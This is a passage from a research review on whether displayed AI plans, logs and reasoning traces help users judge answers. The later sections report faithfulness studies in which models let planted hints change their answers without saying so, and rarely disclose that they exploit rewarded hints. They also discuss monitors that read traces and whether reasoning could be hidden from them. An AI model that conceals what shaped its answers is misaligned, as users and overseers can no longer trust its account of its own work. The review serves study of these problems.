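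Two details weaken this result as evidence about trust. First, only one of the four questions behind the score was about trust. The other three were about whether the chatbot understood the user's goals, needs and intentions, and ratings of its competence did not rise significantly. Second, the group without a panel had no five-second pause, and several people said the pause had impressed them. One trusted that the chatbot "was taking its time to answer me seriously". Others found the wait irritating or thought the sympathy was fake, and some were disappointed because the panel had led them to expect a more personal answer than they got.

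Cox and colleagues could not tell whether anyone trusted the chatbot too much, because a question about neglected parents has no right answer. But trust rose in their experiment even though the text included no information about how the chatbot arrived at its advice.

### Plans that look sound

An agent that acts for its user, for instance by moving money or booking a flight, can show its plan first. This is the closest software equivalent to the path on a car's screen. It lets the user object before anything happens, but that helps only if people can see when the plan is wrong.

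*Plan-Then-Execute* (He, Demartini and Gadiraju, 2025) gave 248 people six everyday tasks and an agent that wrote a step-by-step plan for each and then carried it out in a simulation. Three of the six plans were faulty. In the currency task, for example, the user wanted to buy 10,000 euros and sell 5,000 dollars. The plan put both transactions into a single step, but the agent performed only one action per step, so it left one out. Participants had learned the one-action rule in a tutorial.

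About half the participants could not edit the plans, so they all judged the same ones. They said whether they trusted that carrying out each plan could give a correct result. He et al. report how often this trust was "calibrated", meaning that people trusted a sound plan or distrusted a faulty one. Those figures imply that people trusted faulty and sound plans equally often, 87% of the time. This makes d′ zero and c about −1.1, a much stronger lean towards acceptance than in any of Palod's groups. With 127 people judging three plans of each kind, the standard error of each rate is under two percentage points, but six plans are a small sample of those an agent might write.

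However, some faults were more serious than others. The next table covers the 63 people who could neither edit the plan nor intervene while the agent carried it out.

| Task | Plan | People who trusted the plan | Results that were correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exchange currency | Faulty | 89% | 0% |
| Pay off a credit card | Faulty | 79% | 78% |
| Book a television repair | Faulty | 90% | 44% |
| Set alarms | Sound | 94% | 95% |
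| Book flights | Sound | 87% | 98% |
| Plan a trip to Japan | Sound | 81% | 6% |

The credit-card plan had a fault by the researchers' standards but still usually worked. People who trusted it were not very mistaken, since the question was about the result. The plan for Japan had no fault, but the agent nearly always chose an itinerary that did not match the request. Judged by results, people's trust looks a little different but no better. Depending on the plan, between 79% and 94% of people trusted it, while the agent's success rate ranged from 0% to 98%.

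The Japan task shows a limit of any intent display. An agent may fail to carry out a sound plan that it intends to follow, and users can't foresee this failure by reading the plan, however carefully.

He and colleagues suggest that people trusted the faulty plans because they looked plausible, with a clear structure that covered most of what the user had asked for. They may be right, but every participant saw a plan, so the experiment can't show whether people would have trusted the agent less without one. The three faulty plans were also for the three tasks that a pilot group had rated riskiest, two of which involved money. People tended to trust plans less when they saw more risk, so if anything they should have been warier of the faulty plans, which makes it more worrying that they weren't.

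Seeing the agent at work helped somewhat. After it carried out the currency task, 52% of the same 63 people still trusted the outcome, down from 89% who had trusted the plan. All 63 outcomes were wrong. Letting people edit the plans did not help overall. Most people who could edit them changed at least one. They improved the currency plan slightly but damaged sound plans, and their trust was no better calibrated. The agent ran on GPT-3.5-turbo, an old model, so we can't infer much about current agents from its failure rates. Better agents would make fewer such mistakes, but people would still have to notice the rest.

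### Checking an agent's work afterwards

Many agents also keep a running log of what they have done. In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) watched employees of a large technology company use Magentic-UI, an agent that browses the web and displays its plan, its actions and the reason for each, summaries and screenshots. One task was to work out how much a family would save with annual passes to the Seattle Aquarium. Ten of twelve completed attempts gave a wrong figure. In six cases the agent could not find the price for a child and estimated it, and only three participants noticed. In another task, a participant ordering food read in the log that the agent had put three items in the basket and believed it, although the basket contained two.

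Next, the researchers tested three shorter displays of finished tasks on twelve people. The first was a flowchart of the agent's steps, the second was a written answer with links to the evidence, and the third was a checklist of what a correct answer required, with a list of the agent's assumptions. People recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the linked text and 65% with the checklist. With each display, they recognised at least 83% of correct answers.

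When people wrongly accepted an answer, they most often explained that the agent's procedure seemed reasonable. One wrote, "I think the overall process looks quite reasonable". This is close to what Jacovi and colleagues describe as intrinsic trust. But a flowchart shows only an outline of the procedure, and an agent can follow a sensible outline and still misread a page. Still, people did become suspicious when the procedure differed from their own, and some found errors by noticing a missing step.

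The differences between the displays are uncertain because each display had its own three tasks, which may not have been equally hard, and each figure for wrong answers is based on about 23 judgments. A third study, again with twelve people, tested a new design that built on the checklist. People found errors faster, by 0.65 standard deviations, but were hardly more accurate. When they missed an error, they were also more confident that the agent was right, by 0.85 standard deviations. With so few people these estimates are rough, but they suggest that making checking easier could also make people more confident in answers whose errors they missed, perhaps because they take the ease of checking as a sign that they have checked well.

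In *How to Steer Your Multi-Agent System* (2026), users who built a plan with a language model often inspected its intermediate results at first, but did so much less in the second half of the session. Their trust in language models in general averaged 3.62 out of 7 before the task, and their trust in this particular tool averaged 5.54 during it. Because the two ratings refer to different things, the increase is not a clean measure of the tool's effect on trust. The study also had no comparison group that worked without a visible plan.

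Even a pass-or-fail result can serve as a progress display. In *Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026), 36 people wrote short programs with a coding agent. Their code had to pass an automatic check before they could move on. The instructions said the check covered only basic functions and did not guarantee correct code. On some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the check missed. People failed to fix this defect in 43 of 71 cases, and in 34 of those 43 they rated their confidence that the program met every requirement at 4 or 5 out of 5. They readily found the fault when the check failed and a comment pointed out the problem.

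Every task had a check, so the experiment can't show how much of this confidence came from the check passing. People who caught the hidden defect spent nearly twice as long on the task as those who missed it (10.8 minutes versus 5.8), but were barely more confident.

Seeing the check fail seems to have made people more careful, but only briefly. They caught 12 of the 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task on which the check had failed, but only one of 11 when they had completed one task with correct code in between. The number of cases is small. The tasks also varied in difficulty, but the difference remained after the researchers adjusted for that. Similarly, in the Leeds study of a light on a car, most of the lost trust came back as soon as the signal was right again.

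## Do readers notice errors in the reasoning they are shown?

Readers notice many errors, especially contradictions and invented details, and trust a system less when they do. They more often fail to notice that a necessary step is missing. They also report fewer errors when the conclusion is right or the tone is confident, though this doesn't necessarily mean they are worse at spotting them.

### Why researchers plant errors

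In the exam-problem experiment described in the previous section, people who saw a model's natural reasoning trace accepted wrong answers about as often as people who saw only the answer. Acceptance rates alone don't show whether readers noticed errors in the trace, because someone may spot a bad step and still accept the answer, or reject the answer without reading the trace.

To measure directly whether readers notice errors, researchers insert an error into sound reasoning. Because they know what is wrong and where, they can score whether a reader finds it. They also show the original reasoning to other people, because some readers will report a fault in anything. Reporting an error where there is none is a false alarm, and a detection rate means little without the false alarm rate.

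The weakness of testing readers with planted errors is that the texts are short and tidy. In *When the Chain Breaks*, Chen, Sritharan and colleagues (2026) asked nine experienced users to find the errors in an example of a model's reasoning. The users complained that the text was long and repetitive, and that the model's corrections to its own earlier steps made it hard to connect premises with conclusions. Some could check a step only by searching the web or relying on what they already knew. Detection rates are therefore probably higher for planted errors than for errors in long natural traces.

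### Gaps, contradictions and invented details

Park and colleagues ran the largest of these experiments, the one on moral verdicts introduced in the first section. They began with reasoning that two reviewers had found free of errors. They created an omission by deleting a sentence the verdict depended on and editing the surrounding text to hide the gap. They created a contradiction by rewriting a sentence to negate its original claim, and an invented detail by adding something plausible that was in neither the picture nor the description.

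Each of 800 people saw one scenario and answered questions about errors, agreement and trust, in that order. The figures below come from the revised version of the article, first posted in November 2025. The d′ values, calculated from the reporting rates, measure how well readers told flawed from clean reasoning.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error | d′ | Agreement (1–7) | Trust (1–7) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
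| No planted error | 15.5% | – | 4.21 | 3.23 |
| Omission | 39.4% | 0.75 | 4.00 | 2.86 |
| Contradiction | 69.0% | 1.51 | 3.52 | 2.33 |
| Invented detail | 66.3% | 1.44 | 3.38 | 2.22 |

Conspicuous errors lowered trust, by 0.9 points for a contradiction and 1 point for an invented detail. Even omissions lowered it by a statistically significant 0.37 points. The article's abstract overstates these results when it says that people often equate trust with agreement "regardless of flaws in the model's reasoning". Passengers also became uneasy when a car's voice described the road incorrectly.

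People who missed an error trusted the system almost as much as those who saw error-free reasoning (3.12 against 3.23), while those who noticed one trusted it much less (1.99). The researchers couldn't assign people to notice or miss an error, so part of the lower trust among those who noticed may come from readers who disliked the verdict and were therefore both more suspicious and less trusting.

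Omissions are harder to find because there is no faulty text to notice. Some may also not have seemed like errors, since people leave out obvious steps in ordinary argument. Park and colleagues acknowledge that readers may have filled the gap themselves. Whether that is harmless depends on whether the missing premise was true.

Omissions also seem to be the most common fault in natural reasoning. The researchers had GPT-5.2 look for errors in explanations by six models, and it found more omissions than contradictions or inventions. The article reports omissions in 56–68% of the explanations. In a smaller check, however, only 23% of GPT-5.2's own explanations contained any error, so the first figure may be a share of the errors rather than of the explanations.

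Like human readers, AI models often miss errors in the reasoning they are shown. Asked the same general question as the participants, the six models found 30–68% of omissions and 70–94% of contradictions. In a separate test, telling the checking model to look for missing premises raised its detection of omissions to 90%, but the model also reported errors in half of the explanations that had none. Defining each error type in the prompt worked better. The model found 79% of omissions, with a false alarm rate of 20%. The researchers did not test whether such instructions help people.

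Participants got some help, since the first question asked them to look for an error. Chat agents don't usually ask this, so people may notice fewer errors in everyday use.

### Agreement with the verdict

Across participants, trust correlated strongly with agreement with the verdict (0.82). Error reports correlated negatively with both trust (−0.45) and agreement (−0.29). Park and colleagues take this to suggest that trust mainly reflects agreement with the verdict, not the quality of the reasoning.

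People who agreed more also trusted more, but this correlation can't establish that agreement caused the trust, or that the trust was unwarranted. The researchers made half of the verdicts wrong, according to the labels in the dataset that supplied the scenarios. Someone who rejects a wrong verdict and then distrusts the system is behaving sensibly, but still adds to the correlation. People also gave the two ratings one after the other on the same scale, which tends to make answers similar. The negative correlations are what careful readers would produce, because finding an error is a good reason to trust the system less.

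The verdicts themselves give better evidence, because the researchers decided who saw a right one and who saw a wrong one.

| Reasoning shown | Reported an error, right verdict | Reported an error, wrong verdict | Trust, right verdict | Trust, wrong verdict |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No planted error | 4% | 27% | 4.45 | 1.97 |
| Omission | 31% | 48% | 3.72 | 1.98 |
| Contradiction | 55% | 82% | 3.10 | 1.55 |
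| Invented detail | 51% | 78% | 3.02 | 1.43 |

When the reasoning had no planted errors, a wrong verdict lowered trust by 2.5 points, more than any planted error did. It is reasonable for the verdict to matter more than the reasoning when readers can judge the verdict for themselves and are asked whether they would trust the system with similar judgments. Planted errors still lowered trust by 0.7 to 1.4 points among people who saw a right verdict. When the verdict was wrong, trust was already near the bottom of the scale, so it had little room to fall.

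Right verdicts also made people report fewer errors, by 17 to 27 percentage points, whether or not the reasoning contained a planted error. The verdicts seem to have made people less willing to report errors rather than less able to find them. Sensitivity (d′) was somewhat higher with right verdicts: 1.3 against 0.6 for omissions, 1.9 against 1.5 for contradictions and 1.8 against 1.4 for invented details. These differences are uncertain because each percentage comes from only about 100 people, but they give no sign that right verdicts made readers less perceptive.

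The 27% of people who reported an error in clean reasoning with a wrong verdict may also have been right. Reasoning that reaches the wrong moral conclusion presumably contains an error, perhaps a value judgment that fits none of the three planted types. Counting those reports as false alarms would understate how well readers of wrong verdicts noticed errors.

It is worrying when someone misses an error and relies on the system anyway. Park and colleagues count a response as such a case if the person reported no error but rated agreement or trust at 5 or higher. This happened with 27.5% of omissions, 14.5% of contradictions and 13.0% of invented details. Elsewhere, the article reports 42% for omissions with right verdicts and 35% for omissions with wrong ones. Those two figures cannot average 27.5%, so the size of the problem is unclear. Omissions have the highest rate on either set of figures.

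### Flawed reasoning for a right answer

Readers can judge the verdict in a moral scenario for themselves, but people often ask a chat agent about facts they don't know. In *Seeing the Reasoning*, Sun, Wei and colleagues (2026) had 68 people put six factual questions to a simulated chat agent and decide whether to accept each answer. One question was whether Miami is on the American West Coast, and the agent answered that it is not. In the sound version of its reasoning, the agent placed Miami in Florida, on the Atlantic. In the flawed version, it first placed Miami in California, then noted that the city is on the Atlantic and reached the same conclusion.

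People accepted 94% of answers that came with sound reasoning and 86% of those with flawed reasoning. Their trust in the information fell from 4.09 to 3.81 on a five-point scale. These drops suggest that people used the content of the reasoning to some extent.

However, the answers appear to have been correct in every condition. The researchers took questions from a public dataset and wrote a sound and a flawed rationale for each answer, without changing the answer itself. If so, both percentages are rates of accepting correct answers, and the ideal score was 100%. People rejected about 29 of 204 correct answers when the reasoning was flawed, compared with about 12 when it was sound. The experiment doesn't show that noticing bad reasoning protects people from wrong answers, because it seems to have included none.

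Their doubts were still understandable, because a bad argument is often a sign of a bad answer, and someone who can't check the answer has little else to go on. One participant described becoming more wary when "the final answer seemed more right" but the reasoning pointed to a different one. The 86% also doesn't measure how many people overlooked the flaw, since anyone who knows where Miami is can notice the mistake and still accept the answer.

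Sun and colleagues also write that flawed reasoning reduced trust more than showing no reasoning would. They did not test a group that saw no reasoning, so their data cannot support this. They showed the reasoning with the answer, after a short delay, or only when people clicked a button, and this timing made no significant difference.

### Sounding certain

Both experiments also varied how certain the system sounded. Park and colleagues changed individual words throughout the reasoning, so the same step might contain "perhaps" in the hedged version and "definitely" in the confident one. People reported errors in 50.4% of hedged explanations, 47.0% of neutral ones and 40.5% of confident ones. Average trust was 2.56, 2.70 and 2.70 respectively, and did not differ significantly.

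The researchers conclude that a confident tone suppresses scrutiny. However, the three rates average 46%, which is close to the 48% average for all four kinds of reasoning and well below the 58% for the three flawed kinds, so they seem to include the explanations with no planted error. Part of the drop in reports may therefore be a drop in false alarms, which would be an improvement. But according to the article, the drop was largest for omissions, so a confident tone probably also led people to miss some real errors.

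People missed more errors, but their average trust in the system did not detectably rise. People who missed an error gave trust ratings 1.13 points higher than people who noticed one. Even if missing the error caused that whole gap, a drop of 6.5 percentage points in error reports would raise average trust by only about 0.07 points, far too little for this experiment to detect.

In the fact-checking experiment, a single sentence about the agent's certainty, added after the reasoning, had a clearer effect. People accepted 96% of answers when the agent said it felt very certain about its thinking, 91% when it added nothing, and 84% when it said it was somewhat hesitant. Trust in the information was 4.14, 3.97 and 3.75, in the same order.

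The 12-point difference between stated certainty and stated doubt was larger than the 8-point difference between sound and flawed reasoning. Sun and colleagues had paired each statement of certainty or doubt with sound and flawed reasoning equally often, so readers could not use it to judge the reasoning or the answer. Because the answers were apparently all correct, the harm came from stated doubt, which led people to reject some of them. Stated certainty would probably also have led people to accept more wrong answers, had there been any, but the experiment didn't test this.

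Two differences between the experiments may explain why only one found an effect on trust. Everyone in the fact-checking study saw all three versions and could compare them, whereas participants in the moral study saw one explanation in one tone. Ratings of car displays also differed more clearly when passengers had seen all the alternatives. The second difference is that a sentence about certainty is more explicit than scattered adverbs.

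### The formats people like and the ones that help them check

Designers often choose a format for displaying reasoning by asking users which they prefer. Lim, Shin and Hong (2026), in *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, tested whether these preferences are a good guide. They had GPT-5 solve arithmetic, logic and fact-finding problems in six formats, and kept only the problems it solved correctly in all six. They then put a single error into some of the solutions, and fifty students looked for the faulty step.

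| Format | Errors noticed | False alarms | Correct step located | Votes for most helpful |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 96.2% | 12.5% | 60.0% | 3 |
| Plain step-by-step text | 91.7% | 7.7% | 95.5% | 11 |
| Several solutions and a majority vote | 93.5% | 12.5% | 73.2% | 0 |
| Plan, then its execution | 95.8% | 19.2% | 57.1% | 13 |
| Series of smaller questions | 92.3% | 20.8% | 90.5% | 11 |
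| General template, then its application | 96.3% | 17.4% | 52.2% | 7 |

The other five students saw no difference or were not sure. The location rates cover only responses where the student picked out a particular step.

Students noticed almost every error in every format, perhaps because each student saw the same problem solved in all six formats and could compare the solutions. The formats differed mainly in how well students found the faulty step. They identified it in 21 of 22 cases with plain text but only 12 of 21 with a plan. A gap that large would rarely arise by chance (p = .004 in an exact test), though the evidence is weaker after accounting for the other pairs of formats that could have differed.

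The results for false alarms are much less conclusive. There were two in 26 cases with plain text and five in 26 with a plan, and chance would produce a gap at least that large about four times in ten. Lim and colleagues also count "I cannot determine" as a false alarm, although a student who chose it had not claimed to see an error. Students told flawed solutions from sound ones practically as well with a plan (d′ works out at 2.6) as with plain text (2.8).

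A plan may make the faulty step harder to find because a mistake in the plan reappears when the model carries it out, so readers have two places to point to and only one counts as correct. The errors also differed between formats, and some may have been harder to locate regardless of layout.

The preference for plans was slight, at 13 votes to 11, and plain text received the highest ratings for ease of understanding (4.12 out of 5) and willingness to rely on the reasoning (4.04). But when asked which format made them most confident in deciding whether to trust the reasoning, 16 students chose the plan and four chose plain text.

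People can strongly prefer visual layouts to text without becoming better at judging the answer. In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) turned long reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1 into either a timeline or a set of expandable blocks, both with summaries written by a second model. Of the eighteen people who used both layouts and the raw text, seventeen preferred one of the layouts. They wrote better summaries of the model's strategy with the layouts than with the raw text, and they also found the work less demanding with the blocks.

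But with only the raw text, 17 of the 18 correctly judged whether the answer was right. The number was 17 with the blocks and 16 with the timeline. The problems were easy, which left almost no room for improvement, and Felder and colleagues planted no errors. Their results show that a layout can help people follow what a model wrote, but not that it helps them find mistakes. The summaries also add a source of error, because the second model may misdescribe a step that the reader never opens.

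In a larger experiment, the formats that people liked did help them check the reasoning. Zhou, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Human Verification of LLM Reasoning through Interactive Explanation Interfaces*, gave each of 125 students ten solutions to school mathematics problems. Some read ordinary step-by-step text. Others saw the same steps as highlighted text, as lines resembling computer code, or as a graph, with colours that linked each number to its place in the problem. Students judged 73.5% of solutions correctly with ordinary text and 85.6% with the graph. They also rated the graph highest for understanding the reasoning and identifying errors. Ordinary text was the least popular format overall.

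Nine of the ten solutions contained an error, so a student who called every solution wrong would have scored 90%, better than any of the groups. Greater suspicion could therefore explain the higher scores. It is a weaker explanation for why students with the graph also located the faulty step more often (85.2% against 66.1%), since each solution had four to seven steps to choose from.

These results are compatible with the students' difficulty with plans. Zhou and colleagues kept the steps the same and showed readers the facts needed to check them, which should make checking faster. In the six-format experiment, GPT-5 wrote a new solution for each format, and the plan added text for readers to compare with the steps that followed.

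## Does the shown reasoning report how the answer was reached?

The shown reasoning partly reports how the answer was reached. A model often uses its reasoning trace to reach the answer, especially on problems it cannot solve without one, but the trace can leave out things that changed the answer. The companies behind the leading commercial models mostly withhold the trace and offer a summary instead. When researchers asked readers which sentences in a trace had influenced later ones, the readers did little better than chance.

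### What the companies show

A raw reasoning trace, a reasoning summary and a post-hoc explanation can look alike on screen, but only the raw trace feeds into the answer. In *From Plausible to Actionable*, Herrewijnen, Muscato and colleagues (2026) doubt that any of a model's explanations of itself are introspective. They argue that the model produces these explanations by the same process as its answers, with no access to information about how that process works.

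Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, never gives developers the raw trace. According to its developer guide *Thinking*, which covers models up to Claude Fable 5.2, a different model writes the summaries that developers see instead. The newer models return no reasoning text unless developers ask for it. OpenAI also withholds the raw trace and offers summaries on request, according to *Reasoning models*, its developer guide covering GPT-5.5. Google describes its summaries as "synthesized versions of the model's raw thoughts".

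These guides are for companies that build products on the models, and the makers' own chat apps may work differently. A product built on Claude can show a summary of the reasoning or nothing, but not the raw trace. Products built on open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, can show the full trace. This is one reason so many experiments on visible reasoning use DeepSeek-R1.

Davies and Bearman (2026), in *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability*, mention two reasons for companies to withhold traces: competitors could use them to train their own models, and a trace sometimes contains dangerous information that the answer leaves out.

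OpenAI's guide includes a sample summary for a question asking what the capital of France is. The summary describes the answer as a well-known fact, then mentions the history, art and culture of Paris and adds that "it might be nice to add just a hint of that charm". The answer, "The capital of France is Paris", includes none of that. The summary reads like someone deciding how to phrase a reply, and the only ground it gives for the answer is that the fact is well known.

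A summary can also leave out information that the trace includes. If traces mention a decisive influence 80% of the time and summaries keep half of those mentions, users who see only summaries would learn of the influence 40% of the time. Most of the measurements below use raw traces, so they are probably closer to an upper limit on what these users would learn.

### Planting a hint

In the usual test of faithfulness, researchers ask a model the same multiple-choice question twice, adding a hint the second time, such as a remark that a Stanford professor favours C. If the model answers B without the hint and C with it, the hint presumably changed its answer, and the researchers check whether the trace mentions it. A trace that supports C with principles of chemistry but doesn't mention the professor omits a cause of the answer.

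Miles Turpin and colleagues established this approach in 2023. According to Young's *Lie to Me* (2026), they added biasing features to prompts, such as a pattern in the answers to the worked examples or an answer attributed to an authority. The models' answers shifted, but their reasoning contained no mention of the bias. The forum post *The case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated* is sceptical of the broader conclusions people draw from this work, but it accepts that the experiment rules out the simplest picture, in which the question determines the reasoning and the reasoning alone determines the answer.

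Tamera Lanham and colleagues, also in 2023, altered the trace instead of the question. They cut it short, inserted mistakes or paraphrased it, then checked whether the answer changed. If a model gives the same answer after losing most of its trace, it did not need the missing part. How much the answer depended on the trace varied greatly between tasks. According to *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, it also varied with model size. Within one family, a model with 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers inside a model) depended on its trace more than smaller and larger ones did. A large model may ignore its trace because it can answer without one, so low dependence can be a sign of ability as much as of misleading reasoning.

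The tests detect different faults. Davies and Bearman distinguish three ways in which a trace can be unfaithful and match each with a test:

| What is wrong with the trace | Test | Sign of the fault |
|---|---|---|
| The model had already settled on an answer, and the reasons were made to fit | Plant a hint | The trace omits a hint that changed the answer |
| Generating text helps the model, but the words do not describe the computation | Delete or alter parts of the trace | The answer does not suffer as the words suggest it should |
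| The exact wording carries hidden information | Paraphrase the trace | Accuracy falls although the meaning is the same |

In the best-known hint experiment, Yanda Chen and colleagues (2025) used six kinds of hint, including an expert's opinion, metadata listing the answer, grading code that revealed it, and information from unauthorised access to a computer system. Young reports that when a hint changed the model's answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1 39%. Unfaithful traces were longer than faithful ones, so a reader cannot treat length as a sign of faithfulness. Chen and colleagues also trained models in settings where exploiting a hint earned a reward. The models learned to exploit the hints but mentioned doing so in fewer than 2% of cases.

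Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with the same six kinds of hint and 498 questions, some of them graduate-level science. Hints changed the answer in 10,276 cases, roughly 29% of the times Young gave one. The share of these cases in which the trace acknowledged the hint ranged from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. A model's maker and training method predicted this share better than its size did. Low rates are therefore avoidable in reasoning models, though even the best model failed to acknowledge the hint in about one in ten of these cases.

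The kind of hint also mattered. Traces acknowledged an appeal to consistency in 35.5% of cases and a suggested answer in 53.9%. People often mention what they think when they ask a question. Suppose a user says she is 60% sure that the answer to a yes-or-no question is yes, and an agent that is right 80% of the time agrees with her. If the agent reached its answer independently, she should now be about 86% sure. If it agrees with whatever users suggest, she should still be 60% sure. But if its trace argues for yes without mentioning her suggestion, the agreement will look independent.

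Young also counted keywords, and found that about 87.5% of traces mentioned the hint, compared with 28.6% of final answers. Young takes this to suggest that models recognise the influence of a hint but suppress it in the answer. Keywords are weak evidence for that, because a trace that mentions the professor only to dismiss her opinion also contains the keyword. The 87.5% figure is also nearly as high as the rate Young's more careful method gave for the best of the 12 models. But the gap matters to anyone who sees only the answer, because answers mention the hint about a third as often as traces do.

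### How far to trust the percentages

These rates depend on how researchers decide what counts as an acknowledgement. In earlier work, Young applied three classification methods to the same 10,276 cases and got overall rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points. On suggested answers, two of the methods agreed barely more often than they would by chance.

An answer can also change for reasons unrelated to the hint's content. Herrewijnen and colleagues point out that trivial edits, such as removing a comma, can change a model's output. Suppose 100 answers switch to the hinted option, but 25 of them would have switched after any small change to the prompt. The hint's content didn't influence those 25. If 60 of the other 75 traces mention the hint and none of the 25 do, the true rate of disclosure is 80%, but the test gives 60%.

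How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends on the hint's purpose. Young cites an experiment with 445 logic puzzles in which DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6% of harmful hints but fewer than 2% of helpful ones. A model's overall acknowledgment rate therefore means little without knowing the mix of hints tested.

Planted hints could be a poor guide to ordinary use. In *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild*, Arcuschin, Janiak and colleagues (2025) looked for unfaithful reasoning without planting anything. They asked models whether X is bigger than Y and, separately, whether Y is bigger than X. Models sometimes answered yes to both, each time with a coherent argument, so something other than the arguments must have pushed the answers towards yes. A user who asked only one question would have no way to notice this.

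### Measurements on the newest models

GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, reveals less in its traces than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety report released with it, describes tests in which a second model reads the trace and tries to work out what influenced the answer. Astra's traces were often shorter, and sometimes empty or nearly empty. When OpenAI compared only long traces from the two models, most of the difference disappeared.

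In two sets of tests, the shown reasoning did not report how the model reached its answer. One set used health questions with a planted cue. The cue shifted Astra's answers, but the reason given in the trace looked independent of it. Astra's final answers to these questions mentioned the cue more often than Sol's did, so the trace became less open while the answer became more open, the reverse of the gap Young found.

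OpenAI describes the shift as a change in the distribution of answers, which makes it harder to define a faithful trace. If a cue raises the share of answers recommending a treatment from 50% to 70%, most of those recommendations would have occurred without it. Omitting the cue therefore doesn't clearly make any single trace unfaithful, but if all the traces omit it, a reader can't see its effect from them.

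The other leading companies publish less about this. Davies and Bearman report that Anthropic's own audits keep finding some unfaithful reasoning, though the trend is improving in its more powerful models. They also report that Google DeepMind does not systematically include faithfulness tests in its safety reports. None of the three companies publishes results for all three faults in the table. Each company chooses its own tests, so readers can't use the published figures to rank the models.

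Training may make a model's shown reasoning a less faithful account of how it reached its answer. Developers often reward correct answers and ignore the reasoning, so the training does not encourage the model to report what it relied on. *Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) cites an experiment in which this kind of training lowered faithfulness by 10 to 14 points while accuracy held steady. Accuracy scores can therefore miss a decline in faithfulness.

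### Is a trace an explanation at all?

In *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability*, Barez, Wu and colleagues (2025) argue that researchers are wrong to assume that a reasoning trace explains a model's decision, because models may use shortcuts that never appear in the trace. They found this assumption in 16 of 42 papers on medical AI and 17 of 27 on autonomous systems, two fields where mistakes can do serious harm.

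A trace can be necessary for a right answer and still be a bad account of how the model reached it. Valmeekam and colleagues (2025) found that a trace need not be meaningful to improve a model's answers. Each additional word gives the model more computation before it answers, and that computation may help whether or not the words describe it.

METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, replies in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that the standard hint test is too demanding. METR compares the trace to a scratchpad. A model can absorb an expert's opinion about the answer instantly, so it doesn't need to write anything down. If using a hint takes several steps, at least some of them should appear on the scratchpad.

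To test this, METR wrote 131 clues that ranged from plain statements to small puzzles. One was a note in a software log that gave the expected answer as the number of characters in a Latin sentence plus 4,002. To use this clue, the model has to count the sentence's 54 characters and do the addition. METR classed a clue as needing a trace if the model, made to answer at once, gave the clue's answer a probability of 1% or less. The questions were difficult mathematics problems with whole-number answers, and METR kept only those that the model had got wrong in all ten attempts without a clue. A correct answer was therefore almost certainly due to the clue and not to the model switching answers by chance.

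METR examined 21,272 responses in which the clue was too complex to use without a reasoning trace, and found only three in which the model plausibly neither showed its steps nor mentioned the clue. A separate language model, given the trace but not the clue, detected 99.3% of the responses that had used a clue and wrongly flagged 3.8% of those that had not, which is a d′ of about 4.2 (see the first section). It also detected about 99% of the responses that had used the simplest clues, even though the traces often did not mention them.

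This is strong evidence that traces contain useful information, but METR's looser definition of faithfulness suits a safety monitor better than a user. METR gives an invented example in which the clue reads "answer is 7 + 8 * 2". The trace reads "In a dream I saw I was supposed to multiply 8 and 2", then works through the sum to get 23. It counts as faithful in the looser sense because it includes every step of the calculation. A monitor can see that the model did not solve the original problem, but a user who wants to know why she should believe the answer gets a false account of where it came from. Most people would not believe the dream, but the trace would also have counted as faithful with a more plausible false reason, such as "by a standard result, we multiply 8 and 2".

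Two features of the experiment also limit how far the result extends. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, one of the three models tested, usually ignored the clues, so METR got the models to use them with a prompt it calls rather unnatural. That prompt may have made the models mention the clues more often, though the results held up when METR prompted them to disguise their reasoning. The detector also had one specific thing to look for, while someone reading a model's reasoning about a medical symptom or a tax rule does not.

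METR's argument also applies to fewer tasks as models improve, because it covers only tasks that a model needs a trace to do. OpenAI reports that Astra can do far more without a trace than earlier models could, citing tests by the UK's AI Security Institute which suggest that the length of task a model can manage without one may have grown about tenfold. A newer model might need no visible reasoning to use a clue that forced an older one to count characters on its scratchpad. OpenAI found no evidence that Astra can hide necessary reasoning inside innocent-looking text, so the argument should still hold for tasks that are too hard to do without a trace, though most of what people ask a chat agent is probably easier than that.

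Some evidence from current models is more favourable. Davies and Bearman mention tests of 18 leading models by Mayne and colleagues, who conclude that a model's explanations of itself help people predict its behaviour. An explanation can do this even if it leaves out some of the reasons for the behaviour.

### Unfaithful and right, faithful and wrong

None of these faithfulness scores measures accuracy. Young notes that about 6.7% of the answers in the official key for one question set are wrong, but that this doesn't affect the results because the test measures only whether the trace acknowledges the hint.

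The agent in the first section that simply agreed with its user about 221 gave a right answer and an unfaithful explanation. A model can also explain a wrong answer faithfully. If it calculates 7 + 8 × 2 by adding first and writes "7 + 8 = 15, and 15 × 2 = 30", the trace accurately reports how it reached the wrong answer.

The faithful trace is useful even though its answer is wrong, because the reader can find the mistake and correct it. An unfaithful argument for a right answer doesn't help the user the next time, when her suggestion is wrong. But if she learned that one model acknowledges hints 90% of the time and another 40%, she still wouldn't know which gives more correct answers. She would know only which model's reasoning is better evidence about its answers, and she would have to read that reasoning to benefit.

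### Can readers tell which sentences mattered?

Even a trace that includes everything relevant helps only if readers can see how the model used it. *Humans Perceive Wrong Narratives from AI Reasoning Texts* (Levy, Elyoseph and Goldberg, 2025) tested this with traces from DeepSeek-R1 and Qwen-3 on 15 school mathematics problems. The researchers deleted one sentence from a trace and had the model regenerate a later sentence. If the new version meant something different, they concluded that the model had depended on the deleted sentence.

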